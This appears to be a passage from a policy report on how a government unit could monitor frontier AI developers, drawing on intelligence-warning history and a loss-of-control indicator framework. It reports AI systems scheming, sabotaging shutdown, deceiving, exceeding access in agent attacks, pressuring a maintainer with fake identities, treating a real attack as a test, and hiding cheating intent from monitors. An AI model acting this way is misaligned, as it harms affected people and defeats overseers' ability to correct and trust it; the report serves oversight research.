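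Analysts will disagree about what the evidence means. If four people leave the team that monitors internal models, one analyst may conclude that they lost an argument about safety, and another that a rival offered them more money. The unit should print the minority view next to the majority's, name who holds it, and note what would settle the disagreement, which here might be interviews with the four people who left. US intelligence agencies have long been able to register disagreement with an estimate in a footnote. A written record is useful after a failure because people tend to remember having been worried beforehand, whether or not they were.

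Staff departures can also carry more political weight than they deserve as evidence. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that President Trump made a series of policy changes after a relatively unknown Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI. A unit that had followed Anthropic for two years could have told the White House how many people had left with similar warnings and whether this engineer was in a position to know.

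### Watching for a Soviet attack

The United States created the Watch Committee in late 1950, after the North Korean invasion and then the Chinese intervention in Korea surprised Washington. Its members, senior officers from several intelligence agencies, met every week. In 1954 the committee acquired a permanent staff in the Pentagon, the National Indications Center, where Grabo worked. A small group from the armed services, the CIA and other agencies kept watch there around the clock and drafted the committee's weekly report. The center had no spies, aircraft or listening posts of its own, so it depended on what the agencies chose to send.

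The committee's results were uneven. On 28 October 1956, the day before Israel invaded Egypt, it warned that an attack was close, based on the scale of Israel's mobilisation. On 6 October 1973 it met at nine in the morning, about an hour after Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel, and reported that it could find no hard evidence of a major coordinated offensive. American analysts had seen both armies gather but had largely taken the Egyptian build-up for an exercise. The Middle East was not the committee's main subject, which partly excuses the mistake, but the committee had judged similar evidence correctly in 1956.

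The center's main subject was a Soviet attack on the United States, which never came, so nobody can say how well it would have warned of one. It correctly reported for twenty-five years that no such attack was imminent, but that is a weak test, because repeating the same report every week would have been just as accurate. The government abolished both bodies in 1975.

Grabo observed that analysts who write daily reports spend their time on the newest cable and rarely go back over the previous three months, a problem that extends well beyond armies. She thought that somebody had to have time to do so, and that the majority opinion in a crisis deserved less deference than it usually got. The Watch Committee had staff with time to look back, but it did less well at resisting majority opinion, because its conclusions had to satisfy several agencies at once and wording that everyone can accept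 tends to be mild.

### Alec Station

In 1996 the CIA set up a unit to follow one man, Osama bin Laden. According to the 9/11 Commission's report (2004), David Cohen, who ran the agency's clandestine service, wanted to try out a "virtual station", an office at headquarters that would pursue a subject the way a station abroad covers a country. He had terrorist finance in mind, but the officer he recruited to lead the unit had noticed bin Laden's name in a stream of recent reports and proposed concentrating on him instead. The unit, which became known as Alec Station, started with roughly a dozen people and had 40 or more by September 2001. It could call on CIA stations overseas, and several of its members were on loan from the FBI.

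The unit learned a lot quickly. Jamal al-Fadl, a defector from bin Laden's circle, described an organisation called al-Qaeda that had a committee for planning attacks and had tried to obtain uranium. Much of the government still regarded bin Laden as a rich man who paid for other people's terrorism. By the autumn of 1997, the unit had sketched a plan for Afghan tribesmen to capture him. Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in August 1998.

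The unit recognized the threat early, but some of its members told the commission's staff that colleagues had ridiculed their zeal. Steve Coll records in *Ghost Wars* (2004) that the unit acquired the nickname "the Manson Family" for its reputation for alarm. Since the unit was right about the threat, the ridicule reflects how specialists look to busy generalists more than it reflects the quality of the analysis.

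The unit's worst failure was not passing on information it already had. In January 2000 the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and obtained a copy of his passport, which contained an American visa. An FBI agent on loan to the unit drafted a message to tell the bureau. According to a later review by the Justice Department's inspector general, a CIA officer in the unit told him to hold it, and it was never sent. In March the CIA learned that a second man from the meeting, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles in January. Again nobody told the FBI, and nobody asked the State Department to put either man on its watchlist.

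An FBI analyst working at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center connected the information about the two men on 21 and 22 August 2001, and they went onto the watchlist within days. The FBI was still looking for them on 11 September, when they helped hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon.

Holding back the message was surely hoarding, but unclear responsibility also seems to have contributed to the failure. The CIA's inspector general later found that 50 to 60 people, including officers on loan from the FBI, had read at least one of six cables about the men's travel. One internal CIA message stated, apparently wrongly, that the FBI already had the passport details. The commission concluded that nobody had been firmly in charge of the case. Any of the readers could therefore reasonably suppose that passing on the information was somebody else's job or had already been done. Loaned staff didn't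 solve this, since the agent who tried to tell the FBI needed the unit's permission.

### North Korea from the outside

In April 2009, North Korea expelled the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In August 2017, the agency formed a North Korea team within its safeguards department. The team's job was to monitor the country's nuclear programme, mainly through commercial satellite images and open sources, and to keep procedures, equipment and trained people ready in case inspectors could return.

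The IAEA reported in August 2021 that the small reactor at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, had shown no sign of operating from December 2018 until early July 2021, when it began discharging cooling water. A steam plant that serves the building for separating plutonium had also run for about five months that year, roughly the time needed to process a full load of spent fuel. Analysts could interpret the water and steam because inspectors had worked at Yongbyon for years and knew what each building was for.

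Satellite images don't show what is inside a building. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a visiting American nuclear scientist, a hall with what they said were 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium. They had installed the equipment in an old fuel-production building at Yongbyon in the 19 months since the inspectors left. The team didn't exist yet, but it might well have missed the equipment too if it had been working from the same images. The agency regularly notes in its reports that it can't confirm what the facilities are doing without access.

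A unit outside an AI developer would have the same trouble with the question about unreleased models. Satellite images show a new data centre and perhaps its cooling equipment, but not whether the data centre is serving customers or running a model that does the company's own research. The developer can switch between the two uses without moving any machines.

The IAEA team's other job, preparing for access, is worth copying. A unit that has no access to a developer can still decide which logs it would request, clear its staff to read them and agree on procedures with the company's lawyers. If an incident then persuades the developer to grant access, the unit won't spend the first week on paperwork.

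### What carries over to a company

A permanent unit can carry useful knowledge from one incident to the next, provided it keeps the right kind. Technical knowledge of a developer goes out of date quickly. OpenAI has extended its monitoring since the summer, so anyone who learned the old system in June has to learn much of it again. A record of a developer's promises stays useful for longer. With a good log, the unit can compare what a company promised to do after one incident with what it was doing at the time of the next, even if the managers who made the promise have left.

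Early expertise is harder to get. Alec Station gained its lead because a few people read reports that hardly anyone else wanted to, and no other employer was competing for experts on bin Laden. By contrast, an analyst who understands how an AI developer trains and guards its models is someone the developer would like to hire. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the ceiling on federal pay at around $250,000, a fraction of what companies offer even to median AI talent. A unit could partly avoid this problem by hiring people skilled in investigation or in judging evidence, because not every item in the table above requires a machine-learning researcher.

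Third, a standing unit gives its subject an advocate. By August 2001, bin Laden was high enough on the government's agenda to be named in the heading of a presidential briefing. AI developers already have paid advocates in Washington, which makes an informed counterpart more useful, as long as other officials include it in their meetings. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, the Commerce Department took part in Gold Eagle, a programme the White House launched in July 2026 to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, but the department's AI testing office, CAISI, did not.

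A unit watching a developer could easily get a reputation for alarm too. Wasil and colleagues describe a senior official who hears that a model can automate AI research, doesn't see why this matters to national security, and dismisses the report. But the unit would get far more practice than the National Indications Center did. Developers have disclosed many small incidents this year alone, so the analysts could be publicly right or wrong about modest things several times a year before they had to ask anyone to believe something dramatic.

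Isolation looks like a real danger if each unit monitors only one company. Two units with separate logs might each have recorded only half of the events involving Irregular, the contractor that worked for both Anthropic and Meta. The simplest remedy is to let every analyst read every log and to assign someone to look for contractors, software and people that the developers share.

That remedy faces the problem of hoarded information, which would probably be worse with companies than it was at the CIA. A developer's training methods are worth a great deal to its rivals. If it admits a unit voluntarily, it will want a promise of confidentiality first, and the unit will fear losing its access if it shares too much. Some of this secrecy is legitimate. The unit and the company therefore need to agree in advance on what must go to other developers, to victims and to the authorities, because they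 will settle it badly during an incident. The case of the CIA's cables, which had 50 to 60 readers, also suggests that one named person should be responsible for passing on each such item and confirming that it has arrived.

### What CAISI and UK AISI do now

The American and British institutes are permanent, but as testers of models they are not standing units in this sense.

CAISI's mission statement, published by NIST, describes it as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and collaborative research. The office also assesses the AI systems of foreign adversaries. The statement does not mention tracking what a developer does between releases. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the latest agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, allow tests before a model's release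 and assessments afterwards. The later assessments come closest to monitoring, but they still concern the model, so CAISI would not learn from them that a company had stopped reviewing what an internal model did overnight.

The office has also lacked the continuity that gives a unit its institutional memory. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, got a new name and a narrower mandate in June 2025, and has since changed its name again. Its director Collin Burns left within a week in April 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, stayed for three months, and the director of NIST is now the office's acting head.

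The Associated Press also reports that the office has stopped publishing its research and that White House officials have asked its staff to report to them informally. However, NIST's news page credits the office with a recent document on readiness for incidents in training and evaluation, so the office is still writing guidance, even if its reports on particular models have stopped.

CAISI's $10 million appropriation can pay for only a small staff. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so the whole appropriation would pay for fewer than 30 and leave no money for computing. A government technology fund has lent CAISI another $10 million spread over two years, which brings its annual budget to about $15 million.

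UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of roughly $60 million to $80 million a year, according to published comparisons with CAISI. It can test more models in more depth than CAISI and do its own research on how to control them. But like CAISI, it has access to companies only with their consent, and adding testers would not by itself make it a monitor. Both institutes have knowledge that a standing unit would want, especially a record of what successive models could do and how well their safeguards held.

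### Two proposals for something larger

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed an AI emergency preparedness office with a wider job than either institute. Its staff would forecast capabilities and raise the alarm, but also talk regularly to officials at frontier developers and write plans for particular emergencies. They would include experts in emergencies, risk management and defence as well as AI specialists. Wasil and colleagues modelled the office on the White House's Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created after COVID-19.

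Much of the office's information would come from interviews. A government agency would speak to researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps monthly, about their models' most worrying capabilities, how much AI was speeding up their own research, and whether their company's safety plans were any good. Interviewing ten people a month at each of five developers would mean 600 interviews a year, which a handful of interviewers could manage.

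Interviewing employees might also have worked in one of this year's cases. An interviewer who spoke to the OpenAI team that saw the agents' messages in late May could have heard about them in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, but reaching that team would have taken luck. Employees may also say little if they think their managers will find out, and an interviewer needs enough background to recognise the important sentence in an hour of talk. The proposal sensibly adds auditors who work inside the companies, so the office doesn't have to depend on interviews alone.

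Wasil and colleagues give no budget or headcount for the office. IFP estimates both for its proposal to enlarge CAISI instead of creating a new body. Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis, who made the estimates in May 2026, argue that the government was unprepared for that spring's models, which could carry out large cyberattacks by themselves. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release.

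A fully equipped CAISI would cost an estimated $84 million a year and have 184 staff. This includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million for monitoring the AI landscape and running the evaluations, $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry and foreign governments, and $3.5 million for recruiting expertise. The remaining $32 million would pay for managers, support staff, computing and contractors. By the same estimate, a limited version with basic evaluations and little capacity for anything else would cost $26 million. The administration has requested $27 million for the 2027 financial year.

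"Monitoring" in this budget mostly means testing new models as they appear and tracking how foreign countries use AI. It would give CAISI a much better picture of what models can do, but the proposal to monitor the companies themselves came later. In August, IFP called $84 million a minimum and added that CAISI should be able to place its own staff inside developers, where they would learn about major research projects, internal deployments and attitudes to risk. IFP considers this sort of autonomy, along with a direct line to a senior official, more important than the size of the office. It also wants CAISI to sign contracts with the same developers to support their safety research. The contracts would give the companies a reason to cooperate, but also make CAISI a business partner of the firms it was monitoring.

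IFP hasn't published a separate price for the placed staff. At $350,000 a person, teams of four at each of five developers would cost $7 million a year, about a twelfth of the larger budget. Even today's CAISI could pay for that if it gave up most of its testing. The difficulty is access. A developer that signs voluntary agreements can still refuse to have government staff in the building, or can admit them and keep them out of important meetings.

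Congress has so far concentrated on money and legal status. CAISI has no statute of its own, so an administration can rename it, redirect it or let it decline. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a bill to put it into law passed the House Science Committee in June. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that House Republicans hope to pass AI legislation establishing CAISI before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. CAISI's tasks would include monitoring the industry's development, and it would receive $100 million for 2027 to 2029. The newspaper's wording suggests $100 million a year, which would cover IFP's full version. If the sum is for all three years, about $33 million a year would pay for the limited version and perhaps a few people inside the companies, provided the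 companies let them in.

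## How does a monitoring unit tell a real warning from a false one?

A standing monitoring unit sees many unusual events, such as an agent contacting an unfamiliar server, three safety researchers resigning in one week, or a developer postponing a release. Most of the time the explanation is ordinary. Intelligence services use a method called indications and warning to find the exceptions. Analysts list in advance the signs, called indicators, that they would expect if a feared event were under way. When there is evidence that an indicator has appeared, they log it as an indication. They then judge from all the indications together how worried to be, and often express that judgment as an alert level.

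### Choosing the signs

American agencies began writing indicator lists for a Soviet attack around 1948, according to Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002). They drew on logic (an army needs ammunition before it attacks), on what they knew of Soviet military doctrine, and on how the Soviet Union had behaved in recent crises. Grabo valued real crises highly as a source of indicators. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, analysts refined their lists to match what Soviet forces had done.

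A list of warning signs for a frontier developer could draw on similar sources. Logic suggests that an agent can't attack another company without a network connection. The developer's rules show what its agents may do, and therefore what would break those rules. The Hugging Face attack revealed signs that few people would have listed beforehand, such as agents leaving messages for one another in a shared software service.

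The entries have to be specific. Grabo's colleagues would break "mobilisation of manpower" into a dozen or more separate actions that a collector could look for. A unit could similarly break "the agent seeks access it shouldn't have" into actions that someone can search for in a log: trying to reach a blocked address, using a password that the task did not supply, and registering an account with an outside service.

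Grabo thought indicator lists had limited use. Even a major crisis produces only a fraction of the signs on a good list, and collectors see only a fraction of those, so the number of signs observed means little. Agencies also gave up sorting indicators into early and late ones. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May, whereas preparations for the 1956 invasion of Hungary took a few days. She thought analysts might learn more from compiling a list than from consulting it afterwards.

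Careful analysts can also reach the wrong conclusion by following the evidence. In August 1961 East Germany closed the border between East and West Berlin. Western agencies had good sources in the city, but the signs they saw suggested that Berlin would instead be closed off from the surrounding East German territory. Grabo concluded that analysts should assume that an adversary is trying to surprise them and that they are seeing only a small part of what is going on.

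### A framework for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has made the fullest attempt to apply the method to AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes seven indicators and defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results.

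| Indicator | What the system does | An example the authors cite |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursues goals of its own while appearing to comply | In an experiment, Claude 3 Opus overwrote a new set of instructions to keep its existing goals |
| Manipulation | Finds and exploits susceptible people, or works with other AI systems to get round human control | Models trained on user feedback learned to target susceptible users, even when these were only 2% of the total |
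| Deception | Systematically creates false beliefs, by misstatement or omission | A coding assistant deleted a company's live database and created over 4,000 fake user records |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions, data or human help beyond its limits | None of the 11 groups of cases carries this label |
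| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal that worked in training but isn't the intended one | A game-playing agent, trained with a coin always at the right-hand end, ran past coins placed elsewhere |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually loses its safe behaviour over time | A comparison of ChatGPT's behaviour at different dates |

The evidence is uneven. The ChatGPT comparison shows that the product changed between versions, not that a model's safety declines with use. The paper also counts ordinary security flaws as goal misgeneralisation, and one analysis found such flaws in about 12% of AI-written code. An indicator that covers flaws this common will be triggered every day at every developer, so it cannot serve as a warning.

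The seven categories are also broad, so a unit would still have to write the specific entries under each. The report does this best for unauthorised resource acquisition, where it suggests looking for anomalous calls to other software, unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permission and attempts to move data out. Unauthorised resource acquisition turned out to be the most useful indicator of the summer, though the report had no labelled case of it in February.

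The indications feed into a scale with six levels. "Production" here means real use, as opposed to research or testing.

| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated production incidents; behaviour in real use remains sporadic |
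| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; behaviour that used to be sporadic becomes more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems able to operate outside their intended limits, with behaviour that undermines safety mechanisms |
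| 5, emergency | Controls, including containment, have fundamentally failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale; or a system has pursued misaligned goals by itself, with effects cascading through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

In February the authors declined to take a formal position on which level the world had reached. On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three sets of incidents at Level 2: OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's three breaches, and the incidents UK AISI reported from its own cyber tests. It argued that the behaviour had moved from testing into production and that all three sets showed unauthorised resource acquisition.

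### Which level did the summer reach?

The institute's own findings seem to support a higher level. It identified two indicators in the Hugging Face case, unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation, and having two in the same system is a condition for Level 3. It also noted that earlier OpenAI models gave up when they met the same obstacle in the sandbox, while later ones got through, which looks like the growth in sophistication that Level 3 describes.

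The UK AISI case could be rated higher still. An agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found three indicators in this case (unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), and the Level 4 row lists three or more in a single case. The fake identities are arguably also strategic concealment.

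It is unclear whether the summer's incidents reach Level 4. The row lists widespread incidents, three converging indicators, concealment and measurable harm, separated by semicolons, without specifying whether one is enough or all four are necessary. If all are necessary, the summer's incidents fall short, because UK AISI found no evidence of harm in its case and a handful of incidents at two companies is hardly "widespread". If one is enough, the world was at Level 4 before the framework existed, because the coding assistant deleted the production database in 2025, an episode the paper links to deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming.

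Co-author Ritika Verma offered a different test in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026). She explained that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. Hugging Face contained the attack on its systems, the maintainer rejected the malicious code, and Anthropic's test runs had already ended when staff found the breaches. All of this seems to have been reversible, so by this test the summer's incidents probably stayed below Level 4. This test is sensible, but a reader who applied only the conditions listed in the row could easily draw the line elsewhere.

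The term "production" is also ambiguous at the other end of the scale. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in controlled evaluations, and all three sets of incidents began in evaluations. The institute counts them as production because the agents reached real systems. That seems right, since the companies that ran those systems weren't taking part in a test, but a developer that wanted a low rating could argue from the text that the incidents belong at Level 1.

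"Measurable harm" is similarly vague. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes the year's incidents as causing no significant damage, but the malicious package an Anthropic model published ran on 15 strangers' machines, which is measurable even if the damage was not significant. "Sporadic" could refer to a number or a rate. Four serious breaches are a lot for one company, but very few among the 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched.

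Level 3 fits the summer best, but the wording is loose enough that a determined reader could defend any level from 1 to 4. A unit that adopted the scale would have to decide whether each condition is enough on its own, define production as any effect outside the developer, and set a period over which to count. It would also need a rule for lowering the level, which the framework lacks.

A scale can also be based on severity. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues call an event a "deviation" if it causes some harm but stays below the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though not impossible, to contain. Anything beyond that is strict loss of control. All of the summer's incidents would be deviations. A severity scale is easier to apply than counting indicators,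 but it gives less warning because the grade rises only after the damage has increased.

### What one sign is worth

Whatever scale a monitoring unit uses, it still has to decide how much a particular sign should change its mind. Suppose that in any month there is a 1% chance that a developer has a serious incident that nobody outside knows about. Suppose also that a certain sign, such as unexplained traffic from a sandbox, appears in 80% of the months with such an incident and in 5% of the months without one. When the sign appears, the chance of an incident is only about 14%, because months without an incident are so much more common that most appearances of the sign are false alarms.

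Out of 10,000 months, 100 contain a hidden incident, and the sign appears in 80 of them. The sign also appears in 5% of the 9,900 months without an incident, or 495. The unit therefore sees the sign 575 times, but only 80 of these (about 14%) are real warnings. False alarms outnumber real warnings because far more months have no incident than have one.

A second sign that is as reliable as the first, and independent of it, would appear in 64 of the 80 real cases (80%) and about 25 of the 495 false ones (5%). When both signs appear, the chance of a real incident is 64 ÷ 89, or about 72%.

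The same calculation is quicker with odds. The starting odds are 1 to 99. Each independent sign multiplies them by 80 ÷ 5, or 16, so one sign gives 16 to 99 and two give 256 to 99. This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

| What the unit has | Real cases | Innocent cases | Chance of an incident | Acting pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
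| Nothing yet | 100 | 9,900 | 1% | 99 false alarms |
| One sign | 80 | 495 | 14% | 6.2 false alarms |
| A second, independent sign | 64 | 25 | 72% | 0.4 false alarms |
| A second sign that only repeats the first | 80 | 495 | 14% | 6.2 false alarms |
| A check that finds no sign | 20 | 9,405 | 0.2% | 470 false alarms |

Two sources are independent if whatever caused a false reading in one would not also cause it in the other. A developer's network monitor and a supplier's login records are reasonably independent, but two newspapers that quote the same former employee are not, so the second article adds almost no evidence. If that article would have appeared in 95% of the real cases and 90% of the false ones, it multiplies the odds that the warning is real by only 95 ÷ 90, which raises the chance from 13.9% to 14.6%.

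A monitoring unit can easily mistake agreement between AI monitors for independent evidence. If a model's reasoning has misled one monitor, as happened in Anthropic's tests, a second monitor that reads the same reasoning adds little evidence.

The false-alarm rate matters most. If the sign appeared in 10% of innocent months rather than 5%, one sign would mean a 7.5% chance of an incident and two would mean 39%. The assumed monthly chance of an incident also matters, and 1% may be much too low for some developers. Anthropic had serious breaches in at least two of the first seven months of 2026 without knowing it at the time. If a company's monthly chance was 20% and the false-alarm rate was 5%, a single sign would raise the chance to 80%. A unit shouldn't apply the 20% figure to every developer, because it comes from a company already known to have had incidents.

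Nobody has measured detection and false-alarm rates for the monitoring of AI developers. A unit could estimate them by planting test cases to see how many its monitors catch, and by counting how often a warning sign appears in months when nothing turns out to have been wrong. It would have to keep records for years, because Grabo estimates that things are normal about 95% of the time, so a run of correct all-clears is little evidence that the unit can recognize a real warning.

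Grabo was interested in Bayes' theorem but had reservations about it. When researchers later applied it to the evidence from before the Cuban missile crisis, the odds were more than 3 to 1 against Soviet strategic missiles in Cuba in mid-September 1962. They had reached about even by the end of the first week of October, a week before the Americans discovered the missiles. Grabo thought such exercises made the method look better than it was, because someone looking back can't recreate the confusion and pressure of the time. She also noted that an analyst who dislikes the answer can adjust the estimates until it feels comfortable. She thought the method's main benefit was that it made people examine each piece of evidence and find out where they disagreed.

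### When to raise the alarm

Whether a 14% chance of an incident justifies an alarm depends on how much would be lost from each of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is real, *M* the loss from missing a real incident, and *F* the loss from acting on a false warning. Assume for simplicity that acting in time prevents the whole loss from a real incident. The average loss is then *p* × *M* from waiting and (1 − *p*) × *F* from acting. Acting leads to a smaller average loss when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

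If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the unit should act once the probability that the warning is real reaches 1 ÷ 21, or just under 5%, and one sign is enough. If a miss does only three times as much harm, the threshold is 25%, and the unit should wait for a second sign. A needless phone call to the developer does almost no harm, so the threshold for calling is far lower than the threshold for requesting a halt to a training run.

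Checking a second source before acting can reduce the total harm from false alarms and missed incidents. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, a unit that acts on every first sign has 495 false alarms and 20 misses over the 10,000 months, which together do as much harm as 895 false alarms. A unit that acts only if both sources show the sign has about 25 false alarms and 36 misses, which do as much harm as about 745 false alarms. But if the delay from checking lets through more than about 12% of the damage in the incidents the unit does catch, acting on the first sign does less harm.

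A 14% chance counts as "improbable" on one of the scales Grabo prints for turning words into percentages. An official who reads that word may well put the report aside, even if the unit has correctly decided to act. Grabo argued that the importance of a warning depends on the consequences as well as the odds, so analysts who wrote only that they could not rule out a nuclear attack would be giving a very grave warning. A unit should therefore state both the chance and the potential damage.

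A false alarm does more harm than wasting work. Colleagues may stop listening, which was Grabo's complaint about the reputation of warning analysts, and a developer may become less willing to share information. These harms are hard to include in *F*, but leaving them out makes the threshold too low. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues that warnings can partly succeed, so a count of hits and misses doesn't fully describe a unit's record. OpenAI's misread alarm of 27 June, for example, was a partial success.

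### Operation RYaN

The best-known indicator list that produced its own alarms was Soviet. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began a worldwide search for signs that NATO was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The search was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe it in *Forecasting Nuclear War* as a joint effort with East German foreign intelligence that ran until 1989.

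Much of what we know about the early years comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He and the historian Christopher Andrew published the instructions that Moscow sent to the London station in February 1983. Officers were to count the lit windows and parked cars at government buildings, in and out of working hours, and find out where officials and their families would go in an evacuation. They were to look for unusual activity among church leaders and bankers, whom Moscow expected the government to warn in advance. They were also to watch for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were unpaid.

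Some of the documents in Gordievsky's account are publicly available only as typeset English translations, but *Unredacted* (2014), the blog of an American archive of declassified documents, points out that KGB annual reports and Czechoslovak and Bulgarian files support his account. The East German files add detail about the later years. The KGB created 300 positions for sending and evaluating reports on the indicators, and in July 1984 its chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, set up a new division for the work. The KGB produced a formal list of indicators in November 1984, which is translated in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Project RYaN* collection.

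KGB stations in NATO capitals had to report every two weeks. According to Andrew and Gordievsky, the officers in London were less alarmed than their superiors in Moscow and mostly didn't believe an attack was coming. But they had orders to report signs of one, and an officer who left a sign out risked looking negligent, so they sent alarming information they didn't believe. The reports alarmed their superiors, who asked for more.

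This broke both conditions that make a second sign valuable. False alarms were common, because any large ministry has lights on at night for innocent reasons. The reports also weren't independent, since officers in different capitals were answering much the same questions under the same pressure. Moscow might have taken ten worrying reports as ten separate pieces of evidence, when its own instructions had prompted them all. An AI monitoring unit would run the same risk if it required every analyst to submit a weekly list of concerns. Analysts must be free to report a sign and say they don't think it means anything.

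Historians disagree about how dangerous RYaN was. The argument centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In a 1997 study for the CIA, Benjamin Fischer treated the Soviet fear of attack as real. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board went further in 1990, concluding that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert during the exercise.

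Simon Miles argued in the *Journal of Cold War Studies* in 2020 that the war scare around Able Archer is largely a myth. In his account, Soviet and allied officers followed the exercise closely and understood that it was an exercise, and RYaN was still at an early stage. The East German files partly support him on timing, since the new division dates from eight months after Able Archer. But the London instructions came nine months before the exercise, so the cycle of demands and alarming reports had already begun. There is good evidence for that cycle, but much weaker evidence that it brought Soviet leaders close to launching an attack.

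### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an army on exercise, an AI model has to guess whether it is being tested, and its guess can change what it does. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In that study, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found that models' written reasoning often showed awareness of being tested. They also found causal evidence that models acted covertly less often when they had this awareness than when they didn't.

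A clean test is therefore less reassuring. In the worked example, a check that found nothing reduced the chance of an incident from 1% to 0.2%. But if the model usually recognises the check and behaves well, so that the sign appears in only 10% of real cases, finding nothing reduces the chance only from 1% to 0.95%. If the unit estimated its detection rate from planted cases that the model also recognised, the unit will not know that the rate is wrong.

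A test can make a model look safer than it is, but a model can also mistake the real world for a test and do things it would otherwise refuse to do. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Mythos 5, the model behind Anthropic's malicious package, recognised in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an actual attack and "not okay". It then concluded that the environment was staged and published it.

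A unit can use evidence that depends less on what the model believes. Network records show that a package left the building, regardless of what the model thought it was doing. Monitoring ordinary work, which the think tank's working group also recommends, gives the model less reason to suspect a test. Staff can also record how often a model mentions being tested and give less weight to clean results when it does so often. These measures are not complete protection, because a model might suspect a test without writing that down.

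### Developers who know the list

A developer would soon learn what a unit was looking for, especially if the unit published its indicators or kept asking for the same records. This matters even if the developer is honest. If the unit counts internal alarms, managers have a reason to raise the threshold for an alarm, and if it reads incident reports, staff may start settling small problems by phone. Alarms and reports then become less frequent, whether or not something is going wrong.

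Training can also remove a model's warning signs without removing the behaviour they are meant to reveal. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on a programming task. With enough of this training, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to. A developer that used the monitoring unit's indicators as training targets, even with good intentions, could therefore make misbehaviour harder for the unit to detect.

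The KGB seems to have recognised a similar problem. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's summary of the KGB's August 1984 talks with the East Germans describes a new system based on "objective" indicators that would be hard to manipulate. For an AI developer, these might include electricity use, the login records of outside companies, and the number of chips assigned to a project. Such indicators are hard to fake or outside the developer's control, but most of them reveal less about a model's behaviour than its transcripts do.

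The unit could also keep some of its indicators secret and change them from time to time. The drawback is that developers can't monitor for signs they don't know about, and they are better placed than any outsider to spot most of them. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the broad categories, so that developers know what to guard against, and keep the exact searches and planted test cases secret. The unit should also treat a missing sign as possible evidence. If a developer's internal alarms fall from thirty a month to two just after the unit starts counting them, the controls may have improved, but the unit should check what else changed that month.

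## What do monitors placed inside a company see, and what weakens them?

A monitoring unit outside a frontier developer has to rely on electricity use, login records and whatever the company chooses to report. An embedded evaluator can read the training logs and ask the engineer who wrote the code what the logs mean. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that his company would give such evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same promise that month, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The arrangements that followed differ considerably, and OpenAI's fall well short of what Altman promised.

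### The case for going inside

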